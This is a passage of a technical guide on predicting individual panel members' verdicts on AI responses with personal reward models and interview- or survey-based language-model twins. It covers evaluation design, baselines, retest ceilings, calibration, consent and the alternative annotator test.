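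When each member has several weights, a developer can get the same effect by penalizing the squared distance between the member's weights and the average weights. Shenfeld and colleagues instead penalize the size of the weights, which pulls them toward zero, where the model gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. This penalty stabilizes training, but it treats a member with few verdicts as undecided about everything, even when the rest of the panel is nearly unanimous.

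*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds pooling into the training procedure. Every person starts from the same weights, which are fitted to some of that person's comparisons in a few small adjustments. The program then tests the adjusted weights on the person's other comparisons and changes the common starting point and the scoring functions so that the next adjustments will work better. With only a few adjustments, a new person's weights usually stay near the starting point.

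Pooling makes predictions more accurate on average, but it makes a member with unusual views and few verdicts look more ordinary than he or she is. Cai and colleagues try to limit this by giving more influence during training to the people whose choices are hardest to predict. This could also give more influence to people who answered carelessly, since their choices are hard to predict too.

### Groups, latent variables and ideal points

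A *group-conditioned* reward model either takes a label such as age group or political affiliation as input or consists of a separate model for each group. It can predict the verdicts of a new member who hasn't given any, but it makes the same prediction for everyone with the same labels. The group-only version of jury learning, which had an error of 0.81, is an example. Group labels are therefore more useful as a starting point for pooling than as a substitute for personal verdicts. Predictions for a new member can start at the group's average and move away from it as the member gives verdicts.

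In 2024, Poddar and colleagues proposed a different design, variational preference learning (VPL). A network called an encoder takes some of a member's comparisons and summarizes them as a short list of numbers, z, called *latent variables* because nobody observes them directly. The reward model then scores each response from its text and z. During training, the program adds random noise to z so that the reward model learns to give sensible scores for people outside the training data. The model needs no fitting for a new member, since the encoder computes z from the member's comparisons. The reward model can also combine z with the text in more complicated ways than a weighted sum.

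The main danger is that the reward model ignores z, a failure called *posterior collapse*. The system still produces predictions for each member, but they come from a shared model. Kalra and colleagues observed this in their robot-control tasks. They also note that the encoder takes a fixed number of comparisons, so it cannot use extra verdicts from a member. Even when Bose and colleagues gave VPL more comparisons, its accuracy for new people barely improved. With the simulated users of Shenfeld and colleagues, it scored 80% after both 10 and 20 answers.

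Another alternative, PAL, represents each person as an *ideal point* and scores a response by how close it is to that point. Each point is a mixture of a few prototypes shared by everyone. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the original version stores mixing weights for each person in the training data, so it cannot be applied to anyone else without modification.

The shared model is still a serious alternative to personal models. It learns from every member's verdicts and has no personal component that could introduce errors. On cases where most members agree, personal models add little.

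### Gains for known and new people

Bose and colleagues compared these designs on three datasets. The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons each model predicted correctly, first for people whose verdicts helped train it and then for new people, who supplied only a few comparisons.

| Accuracy for known / new people | PRISM | Reddit summaries | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.0 / 61.0 | 63.2 / 64.3 | 86.3 / 86.4 |
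| LoRe | 71.0 / 71.0 | 66.2 / 66.7 | 94.3 / 93.3 |
| PAL | 70.8 / 59.0 | 64.4 / 63.8 | 85.0 / 86.5 |
| VPL | 64.6 / 58.2 | 63.4 / 62.7 | 86.4 / 86.5 |

PRISM is the closest of the three to a panel that judges value-laden AI responses. LoRe beat the shared model by 7 points for 643 known people and by 10 points for 643 new ones. PAL did nearly as well for known people but fell 2 points below the shared model for new ones. VPL gained less than a point for known people and lost almost 3 points for new ones. A method that works for existing members therefore may not work for their replacements.

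LoRe's result is surprisingly good, given that each person supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. Its advantage over the shared model must come from the personal weights or from differences in training, because its scoring functions are no more flexible. Both models take weighted sums of the same 4,096 numbers, so if everyone had the same weights, LoRe would be a shared model of the same form. Bose and colleagues found that accuracy for new people rose steadily as they supplied more comparisons, which suggests that the personal weights contribute to the advantage.

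Bose and colleagues were testing their own method, however, and may have tuned it more carefully than the alternatives. Cai and colleagues also report that their own method consistently beat the others they tested. A developer should therefore not count on an improvement of 7 to 10 points.

How the data are prepared also affects the scores. PRISM participants rated responses from 1 to 100, and researchers have to convert the ratings into comparisons. One widely used version, described in *P-GenRM* (2026), pairs every two responses from the same conversation turn, except those whose ratings differ by less than 10%. Leaving out these near-ties removes the hardest comparisons, so accuracy on the rest overstates how well a model would predict all of a member's choices. Pairs from the same turn are also not independent judgments, since four rated responses can yield six pairs.

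The Reddit data came from 40 workers who compared summaries of posts, a task in which values play a smaller part. With 150 comparisons from each known worker, LoRe gained about 3 points over the shared model for known workers and 2.4 for new ones. With 100 comparisons, it gained 5 and 6 points. The gains were larger with less data mainly because the shared model was worse. A fair comparison needs a shared model trained on as much data as the developer can get.

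The simulated users are weak evidence for LoRe because their preferences were weighted mixtures of ten existing reward models, which made LoRe's central assumption true by construction. The scores also depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. VPL reached about 86% in this experiment, but *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports about 50%, no better than chance, on the same family of simulated users. The earlier experiment started from an existing reward model that predicted 77% of the choices before further training, while the later one used small general-purpose language models. On a benchmark of personalized text, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found VPL the strongest of the methods that build each person's scores from shared parts, a family that includes LoRe and PAL. The ranking of the methods changes with the data, so a developer has to repeat the comparison on the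 panel's own verdicts.

PRISM also has a limitation that better methods cannot remove. Its participants chose their own topics and seldom judged the same responses, so differences between people are hard to separate from differences between conversations. A personal model might do well by learning what suits a person's favorite topics, without learning how that person's judgments would differ from others' on the same case. Datasets in which many identified people judge the same material avoid this problem. Xu and colleagues point to DICES, for which Aroyo and colleagues recruited a deliberately wide range of people in 2023 to rate the safety of AI responses. Such data can show how ratings differ between demographic groups.

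### How failure shows

If a member's weights describe lasting priorities, they should be similar when the developer fits them to different cases. For the invented panel, the developer can check this by splitting each member's 200 verdicts into two halves, keeping V fixed and fitting the weights to each half. In the two-function example, suppose one half gives a member a first weight of 0.75 and the other gives 0.2. The predicted chance of preferring A would then be 67% or 40%, depending on which half the developer used.

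Whether such a change could be chance depends on the number of verdicts in each half. With ten, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.48, so a change of 0.55 could easily be chance. With 100, the standard error is about 0.15, and the same change would indicate a real problem. The member may judge by different priorities on different subjects, or the scoring functions may omit something the member cares about.

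The developer can compare weights between the two halves only if V is the same for both. Doubling every scoring function and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged, and Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many other transformations do the same. Two fits can therefore give a member entirely different weights but identical predictions. If V has changed, the developer should compare the predicted probabilities on the same cases instead.

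A member's weights can be stable and still predict poorly on new topics. LoRe uses the same weights for a member on every request. This works across topics only if someone who favors caution over directness in medical questions makes a similar trade-off in political ones, or if the scoring functions treat the two topics differently. A random split of the cases puts both topics in training and in testing, so it hides this weakness. A stricter test leaves all the political cases out of training, both for V and for the weights, and compares the personal models with the shared model on those cases. If the personal models beat the shared model by 5 points on held-out medical cases but show no gain on political ones, the developer has no reason to prefer them for a training set full of unfamiliar topics. Their predictions would seem to represent 100 distinct members but would add no information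 about how those members would vote.

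## Building a language-model twin of a panel member

A digital twin may do better than a personal reward model on subjects the panel has never judged, because it can draw on records of the member other than verdicts. If a member said in an interview that a doctor talked down to her, the language model can connect that story with a case in which a chatbot withholds medical information, even if she has never judged a medical case. The resulting prediction may still be wrong, since the same experience could make someone else want chatbots to stay out of medicine.

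### From records to a predicted verdict

To build a twin, the developer collects records of the member, puts a selection of them in a prompt with the new case, and asks the language model whether the member would prefer response A or B. With some language models, the developer can see the probability of each possible next word and compare those of "A" and "B". Otherwise, the developer can ask many times and count the answers, or ask for a percentage. Counting can hide a member's doubts, since a language model may give the more likely answer every time. With any of these methods, the developer should check the numbers against real verdicts. For example, when twins give A a 70% chance, their members should choose A about 70% of the time.

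The order of the options also affects the output. *Synthetic Personalities* cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time, and 54% when the options had symbols instead of letters as labels. A developer can pose each case twice, once in each order, and average the results. If a twin gives A a 70% chance when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the average is 60%.

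### Agents built from two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built twins of 1,052 people chosen to represent the US population. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours. It followed a script from the American Voices Project, in which sociologists ask people about their lives and their views on social issues. It also asked an average of 82 follow-up questions per interview. Park and colleagues used an existing script to avoid tailoring the interviews to their later tests, although some topics appeared in both.

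Each twin's prompt contained the whole transcript, including about 6,500 words from the participant. It also contained notes on the transcript that GPT-4o, the language model behind the twins, had written in the role of a psychologist, behavioral economist, political scientist or demographer, whichever best suited the question. GPT-4o then had to describe the kind of person who would choose each answer, consider why the participant might choose it, and predict the participant's answer. Describing kinds of people could encourage stereotypes, so a developer who copies this prompt should also try it without that step.

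In the best-known result, the twins were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers. Park and colleagues used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of opinions and behavior, and asked participants the same questions again two weeks later. The participants repeated 81.25% of their answers. The twins matched 68.85% of the original answers, and 68.85 divided by 81.25 is 0.85. The twins got about 31 answers in 100 wrong. Random guessing would match 27% of the answers, or 33% after the same division.

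On that scale, twins given only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71%, and twins given a short paragraph the participant had written scored 70%. The interview therefore added about 11 correct answers per 100 over demographics alone. In economic games, where participants divided real money, the errors of the three kinds of twin did not differ significantly.

A developer may not need a two-hour interview with each member. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the twins still scored 79%. However, random cuts leave pieces from the whole conversation, so a 24-minute interview that covered only childhood and schooling might do worse. Twins given bullet-point summaries instead of transcripts scored 83%, which suggests that most of the useful information was in what people said rather than how they said it.

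In the first version of the study, interviews also produced more accurate twins than surveys did. Twins of 100 participants, built from their answers to other survey questions and their choices in the games, scored only 76%. But the revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports 83% for interviews, 82% for surveys, 86% for both together and 74% for demographics. The one-point difference between interviews and surveys gives a developer little reason to choose interviews for accuracy. A record's relevance may matter more than its type. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* found that interview content affected accuracy more than demographics did, and that an interview's relevance mattered more than its length.

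### A public dataset for survey-based twins

Developers can practice building twins from published survey answers before they recruit anyone. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the answers of 2,058 people in the US to 500 questions, asked in three waves a week apart. There are 14 questions on demographics, 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences such as patience, 48 from experiments on biases in judgment, and 40 on whether to buy a product at a given price. A fourth wave, two weeks after the third, repeated the 88 experiment and purchase questions. Participants saw the same version of each experiment both times.

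In the standard set-up, the twin's persona contains the other 412 answers, and the twin predicts the 88. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which used the dataset to compare twins with people across 19 studies, includes an example of a full persona. It is a long list of questions, each with its options and the person's answer.

Participants' answers in the repeated wave agreed with their earlier answers by 81.72% on average. This figure is not directly comparable to the 81.25% of Park and colleagues, who counted only identical answers to the General Social Survey, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. Someone who answers 6 and later 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83 under Toubia and colleagues' method but 0 under Park and colleagues' method.

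The dataset is more useful for comparing ways of building twins than for predicting how well the twins would serve a panel. Most of the 88 questions concern reasoning errors or purchases, and none asks participants to choose between two AI responses.

### How much information to include, and in what form

*Synthetic Personalities* built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984. Each person had answers to 949 usable questions. The twins could draw on 38 demographic facts and up to 728 other answers to predict the remaining 183. The paper tested every combination of three language models (Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3), five amounts of information, two formats, and reasoning switched on or off. These 60 set-ups produced more than 2.1 million predicted answers.

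The accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses on scales. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers to a question also have twins that gave higher answers. If every twin gives the same answer, accuracy can still be high, but the correlation counts as zero.

| Change | Accuracy | Correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 38 demographic facts to all 766 records | +5.2 points | +0.22 | a longer record and prompt |
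| From a written summary to the original questions and answers | +0.8 to +7.2 points, depending on the model | almost none | 2.8 times as many tokens |
| From a direct answer to reasoning first | 2 points or less | −0.02 to +0.07, depending on the model | 3 to 21 times the computing time |

The 728 answers went into the prompts in quarters, starting with the questions on which people differed most. The measure of difference was normalized entropy,

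H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ k,

where k is the number of possible answers and p is the share of people who gave each one. H is 1 when every answer is equally common and 0 when everyone agrees. On average, the first quarter added nothing to accuracy, and the middle two quarters produced most of the gain. The last quarter added about one point of accuracy, but it lowered the correlation in six of the 12 combinations of model, format and reasoning. Adding the questions in random order worked just as well, so ranking them by entropy brought no benefit.

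Qwen 3 scored 65% to 66% with no information about the person, and 76.2% with the full record of questions and answers and no reasoning. Most of a twin's accuracy can therefore come from giving the answer that most people would give. Extra information helped mainly on the hardest third of the questions, where the model did worst without a persona. Moving from demographics alone to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on those questions and 2.2 points on the easiest third.

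The summaries lost accuracy because they blurred people's answers. One woman chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six points, for a statement that she gets annoyed when others take her attention away. Her summary included only that she does not react annoyed, which could also fit someone who chose the second-lowest point.

Using full records instead of summaries would be expensive for the invented panel. A full record took 14,863 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a summary took 5,354. If 100 twins each judged 100,000 comparisons, the personas alone would take about 149 billion tokens with full records and 54 billion with summaries. Presenting each comparison in both orders would double these totals, though developers can save money by storing and reusing the model's processing of each persona. Reasoning hardly affected accuracy and multiplied the computing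 time, so a developer might use it only where the differences between members matter most.

These results may not hold for cases that involve values. Only about seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others were about work, housing or migration, where one fact about a person often implies another.

### Retrieving the relevant answers

A program can search a member's record for the past answers most relevant to each new case, instead of using the whole record. Jia and colleagues tested this kind of *retrieval* on the Dutch LISS panel. They built personas from information collected before 2023 and tested them on answers given from 2023 onward, with 500 people in each of two tasks. In the first task, the models used answers to one-off surveys to predict answers to the panel's recurring questionnaires on subjects such as health, politics and religion.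 The second task did the reverse.

Jia and colleagues compared four personas. The first contained 34 background facts. The second added a profile of up to 1,500 words in which GPT-5.4 summarized the person's values, personality and decision-making. The third and fourth added past answers, up to 20 for each batch of up to 20 new questions. One searched for past questions that shared words with the new ones, and the other used embeddings to find past questions with related meanings, even if the wording differed.

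The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 in that order.

| Persona | Recurring questionnaires | One-off surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 50.7 / 51.5 / 48.6 | 44.6 / 45.8 / 43.0 |
| Background and profile | 52.1 / 52.8 / 49.7 | 45.5 / 46.7 / 44.2 |
| With answers retrieved by shared words | 52.9 / 53.6 / 51.0 | 45.1 / 45.9 / 44.2 |
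| With answers retrieved by meaning | 53.1 / 53.4 / 51.0 | 45.2 / 46.2 / 44.3 |

Without any information about the person, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers in the first task and 44.5% in the second. In the first task, adding retrieval to the profile raised the match rate by about one point and brought the spread of answers closer to that of the human answers. In the second task, it left exact matches unchanged or slightly lower for two of the models, probably because people's records held few answers related to the one-off topics. A panel's new cases may be just as unfamiliar, so a developer should check that retrieval finds related material before relying on it.

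Members who have answered few questions may gain less than these figures suggest, because Jia and colleagues selected the people in each demographic group who had answered the most.

### Past verdicts with reasons

The tests above used interviews and survey answers, so they don't show how much past verdicts on AI responses would help a twin. Past verdicts are the closest match to what the twin has to predict, and a short reason could make each one more informative. Two members might reject the same response about polygyny in Senegal, one because it moralizes and the other because it leaves out the Islamic context. Their reasons suggest they would disagree about a later response that gives the Islamic context but still moralizes.

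People's stated reasons can be incomplete, or invented after the choice. To test whether including reasons helps, the developer can build two twins of each member, one prompted with verdicts alone and the other with verdicts and reasons, and compare how well they predict verdicts that are in neither prompt.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Prompting gives the language model new text but leaves its parameters unchanged. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the parameters so that the model gives higher probability to the answers people gave. In each training example, the model receives a persona and a case, and the penalty depends on the probability it gives to the member's recorded verdict, as with a reward model. The invented panel could supply 20,000 such examples for one shared model. The persona in the prompt would still distinguish the members, so a new member would need a new persona but no further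 training.

Researchers have usually trained on far more data. *Synthetic Personalities* describes work by Binz and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. The model's predictions improved for new participants and carried over to new tasks. Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 2.9 million answers from 210 social science experiments, and these models matched the spread of answers in unseen studies 12% to 13% better than GPT-4o. Ahn and colleagues found that matching the spread of answers better doesn't guarantee better predictions of individuals' answers.

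The choice of starting model also matters. In later work that *Synthetic Personalities* cites, Binz and colleagues found that models behave less like people after the further training that follows their initial training on text. A developer who plans to fine-tune therefore has reason to try the version from before that further training as well as the finished chatbot.

### What to ask members, and what consent to obtain

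The developer should collect material for the twins at recruitment, because some members will leave. Of the 2,509 people who finished the first wave of Twin-2K-500, 18% did not finish the fourth, about a month later. At that rate, a developer who wants complete records from 100 members should recruit about 122.

A recruitment session could begin with basic demographic questions and about 100 survey questions on the subjects the cases will cover. The survey questions would take about 25 minutes at the pace of the Twin-2K-500 participants. In a half-hour interview, members could then explain how they weigh the values in dispute, such as caution against helpfulness, and describe experiences that shaped their views. While judging the cases, members could give a one-sentence reason for some of their verdicts. Two weeks later, they could judge a few of the cases again to show how consistent they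 are. The developer should save the exact questions and answers, since it can always summarize them later, and should keep the test cases out of the survey and interview.

Members need to agree to being simulated as well as to answering questions. Park and colleagues spent over six months working out a consent procedure with their university's ethics board. They told participants that researchers would use their data to build models that simulate how they might behave, that removing names could not guarantee anonymity, and that more powerful future models might infer more from the same data. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years the researchers will try to honor requests to remove data. Other researchers can freely use combined answers to fixed questions, but they need approval to get individual answers to new ones.

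That consent covered only academic research, so a company would need to ask for broader consent. Its panel members should know that verdicts predicted in their names will help train a commercial product, which other companies' models will process their records, and who can ask their twins new questions. A company can seldom avoid this by using an existing survey panel. LISS allows only non-commercial scientific or policy-relevant use, and the license for the German data ruled out closed commercial models, so *Synthetic Personalities* used models that could run on the researchers' own hardware.

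The way a developer builds a twin also limits what they can promise a member who withdraws. If the member's data appear only in a prompt, the developer can delete the data and stop using the twin. If the developer fine-tuned a model on the data, reliably removing their influence requires retraining the model without them. Any AI model already trained on the twin's verdicts would also need retraining. The consent form should state which of these steps the developer will take if a member leaves.

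## Testing the models on new cases and new people

Before twins or personal reward models judge 100,000 comparisons, the developer should check their predictions against real verdicts not used to build them. The developer should also choose the measures and pass marks before seeing any results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) registered 164 outcomes in advance for 19 studies that compared twins with the people they simulate.

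### Splitting the data by case and by member

The developer sets aside some members and some cases, which divides the verdicts into four cells. With 20 of the invented panel's 100 members and 40 of its 200 cases set aside, the cells look like this:

| | 160 fitting cases | 40 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 fitting members | 12,800 verdicts for building the models | 3,200 verdicts: known members on new cases |
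| 20 held-out members | 3,200 verdicts: new members on known cases | 800 verdicts: new members on new cases |

The 3,200 verdicts by known members on new cases matter most, because nearly all training comparisons are new cases. A good score on the 12,800 fitting verdicts is weak evidence that a model predicts well, since it may have memorized them. A held-out member's twin still needs a persona, and a personal reward model needs some of the member's verdicts to set its weights. The developer could use 80 of each held-out member's verdicts on known cases for this and test on the other 80.

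Ahn and colleagues show that testing a model on its training data can be misleading. They scored a language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. The squared correlation between predicted and actual individual deviations was 7.57% on those experiments and 0.73% on 40 others. A general-purpose model without this fine-tuning scored 1.50% and 1.77%, respectively. A developer who tested only on the 170 training experiments would have concluded that fine-tuning raised the score fivefold.

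Holding out single cases at random isn't enough if some cases are near-duplicates. Two prompts may ask almost the same medical question, and two comparisons may share a response. If a member prefers A to B and B to C in the fitting data, a model can infer that the member prefers A to C without learning anything about the member's values. The developer should therefore keep all comparisons from the same or closely similar prompts on the same side of the split. The twins' personas should also exclude survey answers that nearly repeat a test case.

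Twins, like personal reward models, also need the stricter test of holding out a different whole topic each time. If they score much lower on held-out topics than on random held-out cases, the lower score is the better guide to how they will do on an unfamiliar training set.

The 3,200 test verdicts also provide less information than 3,200 independent observations would, because each member contributes 40 of them and each case 80. To get a realistic margin of error, the developer can recompute the score many times, randomly sampling members and cases rather than individual verdicts.

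### The baselines a simulated panelist must beat

A raw accuracy score says little about a model. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, and on that scale random answers scored 62.9% and twins 74.8%. The developer should score several baselines on exactly the same verdicts:

| Baseline | What it uses | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Empty persona | The same language model without facts about the member | The member's record improves predictions |
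| Demographics only | Age, gender, education and similar facts | The rest of the record adds something |
| Another randomly chosen member | A prediction built from someone else's record | The improvement depends on having the right person's record |
| Simple regression | The same records and other members' verdicts | The language model finds more than basic statistics would |
| Case average | Other members' verdicts on the same case | The model knows how this member differs from the panel |

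For a personal reward model, the counterparts of the first three are a shared model, a group-conditioned model and the same model with another member's weights.

For each case, Ahn and colleagues used people's survey records to predict their deviations with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. They fitted the regression to some participants' answers and tested it on others. In Peng and colleagues' data, the squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations was 9.00% for the regression and 4.44% for the twins. Unlike the twins, the regression was fitted to other people's answers to the same question, so the comparison mainly shows that the records contain information the twins did not use. Peng and colleagues estimated that a conventional machine-learning model would need about 180 participants' answers to the new question to match the twins' correlation.

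The case average has a similar advantage. Nobody knows it for a case that no human has judged, so a developer cannot use it to label the 100,000 training comparisons. The study of personas built from the Dutch LISS panel left majority answers out of its baselines for this reason. The case average is still worth including to test whether a twin adds information about the individual member. The developer should compute it without the verdict of the member being predicted, so that the answer doesn't leak into the baseline. A twin that fails to beat the case average may still be useful for predicting the spread of opinion on new cases, and the developer should report separately how far its predicted averages are from the real ones.

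### Why correlation must run across people

Suppose two members rate three responses from 1 to 7. One gives 3, 4 and 7, and the other gives 1, 4 and 5, so the average ratings are 2, 4 and 6. A model that predicts these averages for both members has a correlation of 0.96 with each member's ratings, but only because some responses are better liked than others. Its predictions don't capture any difference between the two members.

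The developer should instead take one case at a time and check whether the members who gave higher ratings also have higher predictions. Predicting the case average cannot raise this correlation, because the average is the same for every member. Peng and colleagues computed the correlation this way and got an average of about 0.2. They point out that the higher figure in the study of interview-based twins came from correlating answers across questions for each participant. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) computed both kinds of correlation for the same twins. On a set of reasoning tasks, most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would give. Correlations across questions were medium to large.

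With 20 members, the correlation on a single case has a standard error of roughly 0.24, so the developer should average over many cases. Cases where the model predicts the same verdict for everyone should again count as zero, because leaving them out would hide the model's failure to distinguish people on them.

### The retest calculation

People don't always repeat their verdicts, which limits how well any model can predict them. The developer estimates this limit, called the *retest ceiling*, by asking members to judge some cases again after a few weeks, when they are less likely to remember their first verdicts.

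Suppose the members repeat 85% of their verdicts, the twins match 76%, and the case average matches 75%. Researchers usually divide the twins' score by the retest score, and 76/85 is 89%, which sounds close to perfect. But the case average gets 75/85, or 88%, without knowing anything about the member. A more informative figure is the share of the available gain:

(twin − baseline) / (retest − baseline) = (76 − 75) / (85 − 75) = 10%.

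The twins have gained one point out of a possible ten. This trap also exists in real data. When Ahn and colleagues recalculated the scores for Twin-2K-500, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy and the case average reached 92.6%, so the twins' share of the available gain was negative.

The 85% repeat rate is a cautious estimate of the best possible accuracy. A member who would approve of a response 80% of the time gives the same verdict twice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts approval would be right 80% of the time. If members repeat 85% of their verdicts overall, the best possible accuracy is between 85% and about 92%. It is near 85% if all the inconsistency comes from cases where members are equally likely to give either verdict, and near 92% if every verdict is equally unstable. The twins' share of the available gain is then between 6% and 10%. These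 figures assume that members neither remember their first verdict nor change their minds before the second.

For correlations, the developer can estimate the ceiling directly from the individual deviations. In Twin-2K-500, the deviations on the two occasions correlated at 0.612. Ahn and colleagues infer that 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable and that no model's squared correlation can exceed 0.612.

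### Calibration of predicted probabilities

Many later steps use the predicted probabilities themselves, so the developer needs to check whether they are right. The usual way is to sort the 3,200 predictions for known members on new cases into ten groups, from the lowest predicted chance of approval to the highest. In each group, the average prediction should be close to the share of members who approved. With 320 verdicts in a group, if the true approval rate were 70%, the observed rate would usually fall between about 65% and 75%, or in a wider range if verdicts on the same case tend to agree. The developer should repeat the check by topic and by demographic group, because a model can look calibrated overall while being overconfident for one group and underconfident for another.

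Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. The developer can multiply each prediction's log-odds by a fitted constant. If the best constant is 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a prediction of 90% becomes 75%. The constant should be fitted on cases that are in neither the model's fitting data nor the final test.

This correction leaves the order of the predictions unchanged, so it cannot make a model better at telling members apart. Forcing the predictions to have the same spread as human answers doesn't help either. When Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' personality answers to match the human distribution, the correlations across people fell. A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell members apart, so the developer should report the Brier score along with calibration.

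### Memorized surveys

A language model may have seen a public survey or a famous experiment during training. Its predictions can then look accurate because it is reproducing published results, and it may do much worse on a newly written case. Peng and colleagues raise this concern about the two earlier studies of digital twins, which both used known surveys and experiments. Published results usually give averages, so memorization will tend to improve predictions of case averages more than predictions of individuals' answers, unless those answers are also public.

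Recall can also distort results in the other direction. In one classic experiment, people estimate the number of African countries after seeing an unrelated number, which pulls their estimates toward it. Twins built on three of the language models that Zhang and Ma tested gave the correct answer, 54, between 93% and nearly 100% of the time. They recalled the fact instead of estimating as their members would.

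The developer should write new test cases, keep the cases and the verdicts off the internet, and use a language model whose training data end before the panel met. If some test cases come from a public dataset, the developer can compare the scores on those cases with the scores on new cases about the same topics to see whether the public ones have inflated the overall score.

### Wording, option order and the choice of prompt

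The developer should write several versions of each test case with the same meaning, present each with the two responses in both orders, and count how often a simulated panelist's verdict changes. Some members would also change their verdicts, so the developer should assign the versions to members at random to measure how much wording and order affect them. The simulated panelists' verdicts should shift by about the same amount in the same direction. If a change of order shifts the panel's approval by 2 points and the simulated panelists' approval by 15, the simulated panelists are responding to something other than the members' values.

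Trying many prompts and reporting the best one on the test cases also inflates the score. In *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), language models passed a test for replacing human annotators in 35.3% of combinations of model and dataset, and in 47.3% when each model could use its best prompting technique. Some of the difference may be real improvement, but some may come from picking the luckiest of several attempts. The developer should choose the prompt on separate cases and use the test cases only once.

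### The structure of a measure

A developer may want to combine several verdicts into a score, such as how much a member values caution. Even if twins predict each verdict fairly well, the score may not mean the same thing for twins as for people. Zhang and Ma apply two ideas from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. *Construct representation* concerns the processes that produce the answers, and *nomothetic span* concerns how the scores relate to other measures. For example, if cautious members tend to favor strict safety laws, cautious twins should too, and to the same degree.

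They tested this with personality questionnaires by comparing the network of correlations between questions in people and in twins. The weaker of two standards, configural invariance, requires the questions to fall into the same groups in both. One language model met it regardless of how much information the twins had. The stricter standard, metric invariance, also requires each question to be tied to its group as strongly in the twins as in people. No comparison met it, and the ties were often stronger in the twins.

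Suppose eight of the panel's cases measure caution, and the average correlation between any two of them is 0.2 among members but 0.6 among their twins. Even if the twins reproduce the members' split on every case, their total scores will spread about one and a half times as widely. The simulated panel will seem to contain two camps, and the same twins will be outvoted repeatedly, though the members' alliances shift from case to case. The developer can detect this by comparing the correlations between cases among members with those among twins.

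Changing one fact in a persona to measure its effect is also risky. Zhang and Ma warn that if a developer changes a twin's age to 65, the model's answers may also reflect retirement, poorer health or a lower income, so the change in the verdict would not be the effect of age alone.

### The alternative annotator test

The checks so far give scores but no rule for deciding whether a model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one for projects that want to replace human annotators with a language model. In the terms of the panel, it works as follows:

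1. Leave out one member. For each case, compute the share of the remaining members who agree with the model and the share who agree with the member left out.
2. Let ρ_model be the fraction of cases on which the model's agreement is at least as high as the member's, and ρ_member the fraction on which the member's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count toward both.
3. Test the null hypothesis that ρ_model ≤ ρ_member − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model's lower cost.
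4. Repeat for every member, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the members.

The test statistic for each member is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where d is ρ_member − ρ_model, s is the standard deviation of that difference across cases, and n is the number of cases. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts. They recommend at least three annotators and find that 50 to 100 cases are usually enough.

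The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that, out of 100 cases, the model does at least as well as a member on 80, and the member does at least as well as the model on 82. Then d is 0.02 and s is about 0.62. The model does not win with an ε of 0.1, which gives a t of −1.3, but it wins with an ε of 0.2, which gives a t of −2.9.

Passing the test justifies using the model in place of one more annotator from the same pool, on similar cases, when the goal is to approximate the group's shared judgment. It does not justify using the model as a twin of a particular member. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when agreement is the measure, the best possible model always gives the majority's verdict. If a panel of 100 splits 60 to 40 on a case, such a model scores the same as the 60 and higher than the 40. If the same 40 members dissent on every case, a perfect twin of one of them scores lower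 than the 60 and fails the test.

### A version for members who judged different cases

Each participant in OpenAI's panel reviewed only 5 to 20 prompts. The alternative annotator test needs at least 30 cases per person for its usual statistics, so it doesn't suit a panel like this. Omar and colleagues designed a version that needs at least three verdicts on each case but no record of who gave them.

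A program draws a random sample of cases, with repeats allowed, and picks three human verdicts on each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's verdict and compares how well the two sets of verdicts agree internally. The measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The null hypothesis is that

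R_mixed + ε ≤ R_human,

where R_human and R_mixed are the agreement before and after the replacement. With three verdicts per case, ε is 0.1 × (1 − R_human), so the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.30, the allowance is 0.07. The program repeats the draw several hundred times, and the model passes if R_mixed + ε − R_human is above zero at the 5th percentile. About 100 cases are often enough.

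### How far these tests fit cases without a correct answer

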